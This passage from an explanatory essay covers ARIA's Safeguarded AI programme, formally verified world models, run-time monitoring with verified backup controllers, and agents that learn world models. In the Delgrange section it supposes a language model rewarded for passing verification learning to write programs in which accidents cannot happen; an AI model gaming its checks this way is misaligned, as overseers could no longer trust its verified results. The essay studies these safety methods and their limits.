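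The programme has also given up on its gatekeeper consensus for now. Nora Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement has become "less likely" and that the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. Dalrymple remains a technical adviser. The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* page shows that cybersecurity funding is open and that some of the theory projects have closed while others continue.

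ARIA attributes these changes to the pace of AI progress, not to any failure to model physical systems. Still, it has chosen to start with software, where accurate models are easiest to get because a program is already a precise mathematical object. There is also a precedent in HACMS, an American military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. Energy, transport and medical devices remain later goals. One early project, on medicine supply chains, is continuing with industrial partners. Its team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the industry's processes.

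### If the model turns out to be wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues do not expect the world model to always be right. They propose monitoring the AI system while it runs and switching to a trustworthy backup if the world departs from the model. They also suggest approving the system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. A shorter period means fewer steps, so (1 − ε)ⁿ stays closer to 1.

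As in the driving cases, this works only if the monitor detects the mismatch in time and a safe action is still available. A car can usually brake, but an AI system cannot take back dangerous information it has published.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* ranks run-time monitoring as the most mature approach for agents built on language models, and the only one with demonstrated use in production. Monitoring's guarantees cover a single step or a short series of steps. In one study of agents that carry out transactions for customers, blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

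### World models that an agent learns

If people cannot write a model of an open world, an AI system might learn one. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes agents that learn a model, check their plans against it and keep estimating how far to trust it. His example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse without hitting workers or other robots. When a corridor is unexpectedly blocked, the software goes through a loop:

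1. A language model proposes a revised specification or divides the task into smaller ones.
2. It writes a program that describes how the warehouse now behaves, in a language that a model checker can read.
3. The model checker tests whether the program meets the specification and reports any counterexamples.
4. The language model corrects the program, and the software derives a new policy from it.
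5. The robot follows the policy for a while, collects new observations and starts again.

Researchers have tested some of the components. Delgrange cites work on learning world models with a measurable error, and a 2026 policy-improvement method guaranteed not to make the policy worse. That guarantee builds on a rule much like the one in µ-learning, which accepts a change only if every model consistent with the data supports it. He reports no experiment with the complete loop, and warns that the generated programs may be inconsistent, that repeated verification may be slow and that small errors in the model or specification may grow.

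The model checker in step 3 checks the program against the specification, not against the warehouse. Delgrange describes a robot that discovers a rarely used shortcut. Its model wrongly predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never seen the forklifts there. Suppose the robot has taken the shortcut 20 times without meeting a forklift. A program in which forklifts never appear there fits these observations, and the model checker would confirm that the route is safe. But the observations are also consistent with a forklift on as many as 14% of trips, at 95% confidence. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark such routes as uncertified until the agent has enough data, which again requires a sound estimate of the model's error.

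He also suggests rewarding the language model for programs that pass verification. This could make the problem worse, because a language model trained to produce successful proofs could learn to write programs in which accidents cannot happen, like the faulty cruise-control model whose equations ruled out speeding. The reward would also have to depend on how well the program predicts new observations.

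Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, also want AI to help build models of physical systems, but only as an assistant whose work is independently checked. AI would turn camera images into an explicit list of objects and their relations, and mark anything uncertain as "unknown". It would also write specifications, which engineers would compare with the machine's observed behaviour. If a monitor found a violation, a verified backup controller would take over. Like Delgrange's paper, this is a research agenda, and it lists the accuracy of such simplified models among the open problems.

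### Cheaper proofs, but no cheaper observations

Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help with models. The prediction about proofs has clearly come true. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (August 2026) describes how one person, using a team of AI agents and ordinary consumer subscriptions, built a complete computing system in five weeks, from an application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. Every layer had some degree of formal verification. The developer was a specialist in formal methods and does not claim that others would get the same result. In his account, verification made such a large amount of AI-written work usable and was no longer an extra burden.

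*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the whole field, likewise expects AI coding agents to bring verification to systems that used to be too expensive to verify. When every new model needed months of expert work, engineers had a strong reason to keep an old one that no longer fitted. If a proof takes hours, they can correct the model after each mismatch and prove the controller safe again.

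A chip is an unusually favourable case, however, because, unlike a road or a patient, it is manufactured to match a model. GPT-5's proofs in KeYmaera X took the equations of motion as given. AI can also suggest equations, but somebody has to compare them with what really happens to find out whether they are accurate.

The formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to test miles shows how long it can take to check a model by observation. An observer needs about 3 million steps without a mismatch to show with 95% confidence that the model is wrong in at most one step in a million. A car that makes a decision every half second would need 17 days of driving, and a fleet of 100 such cars would need about four hours. If each step is one day in a national economy, the check would take 8,200 years.
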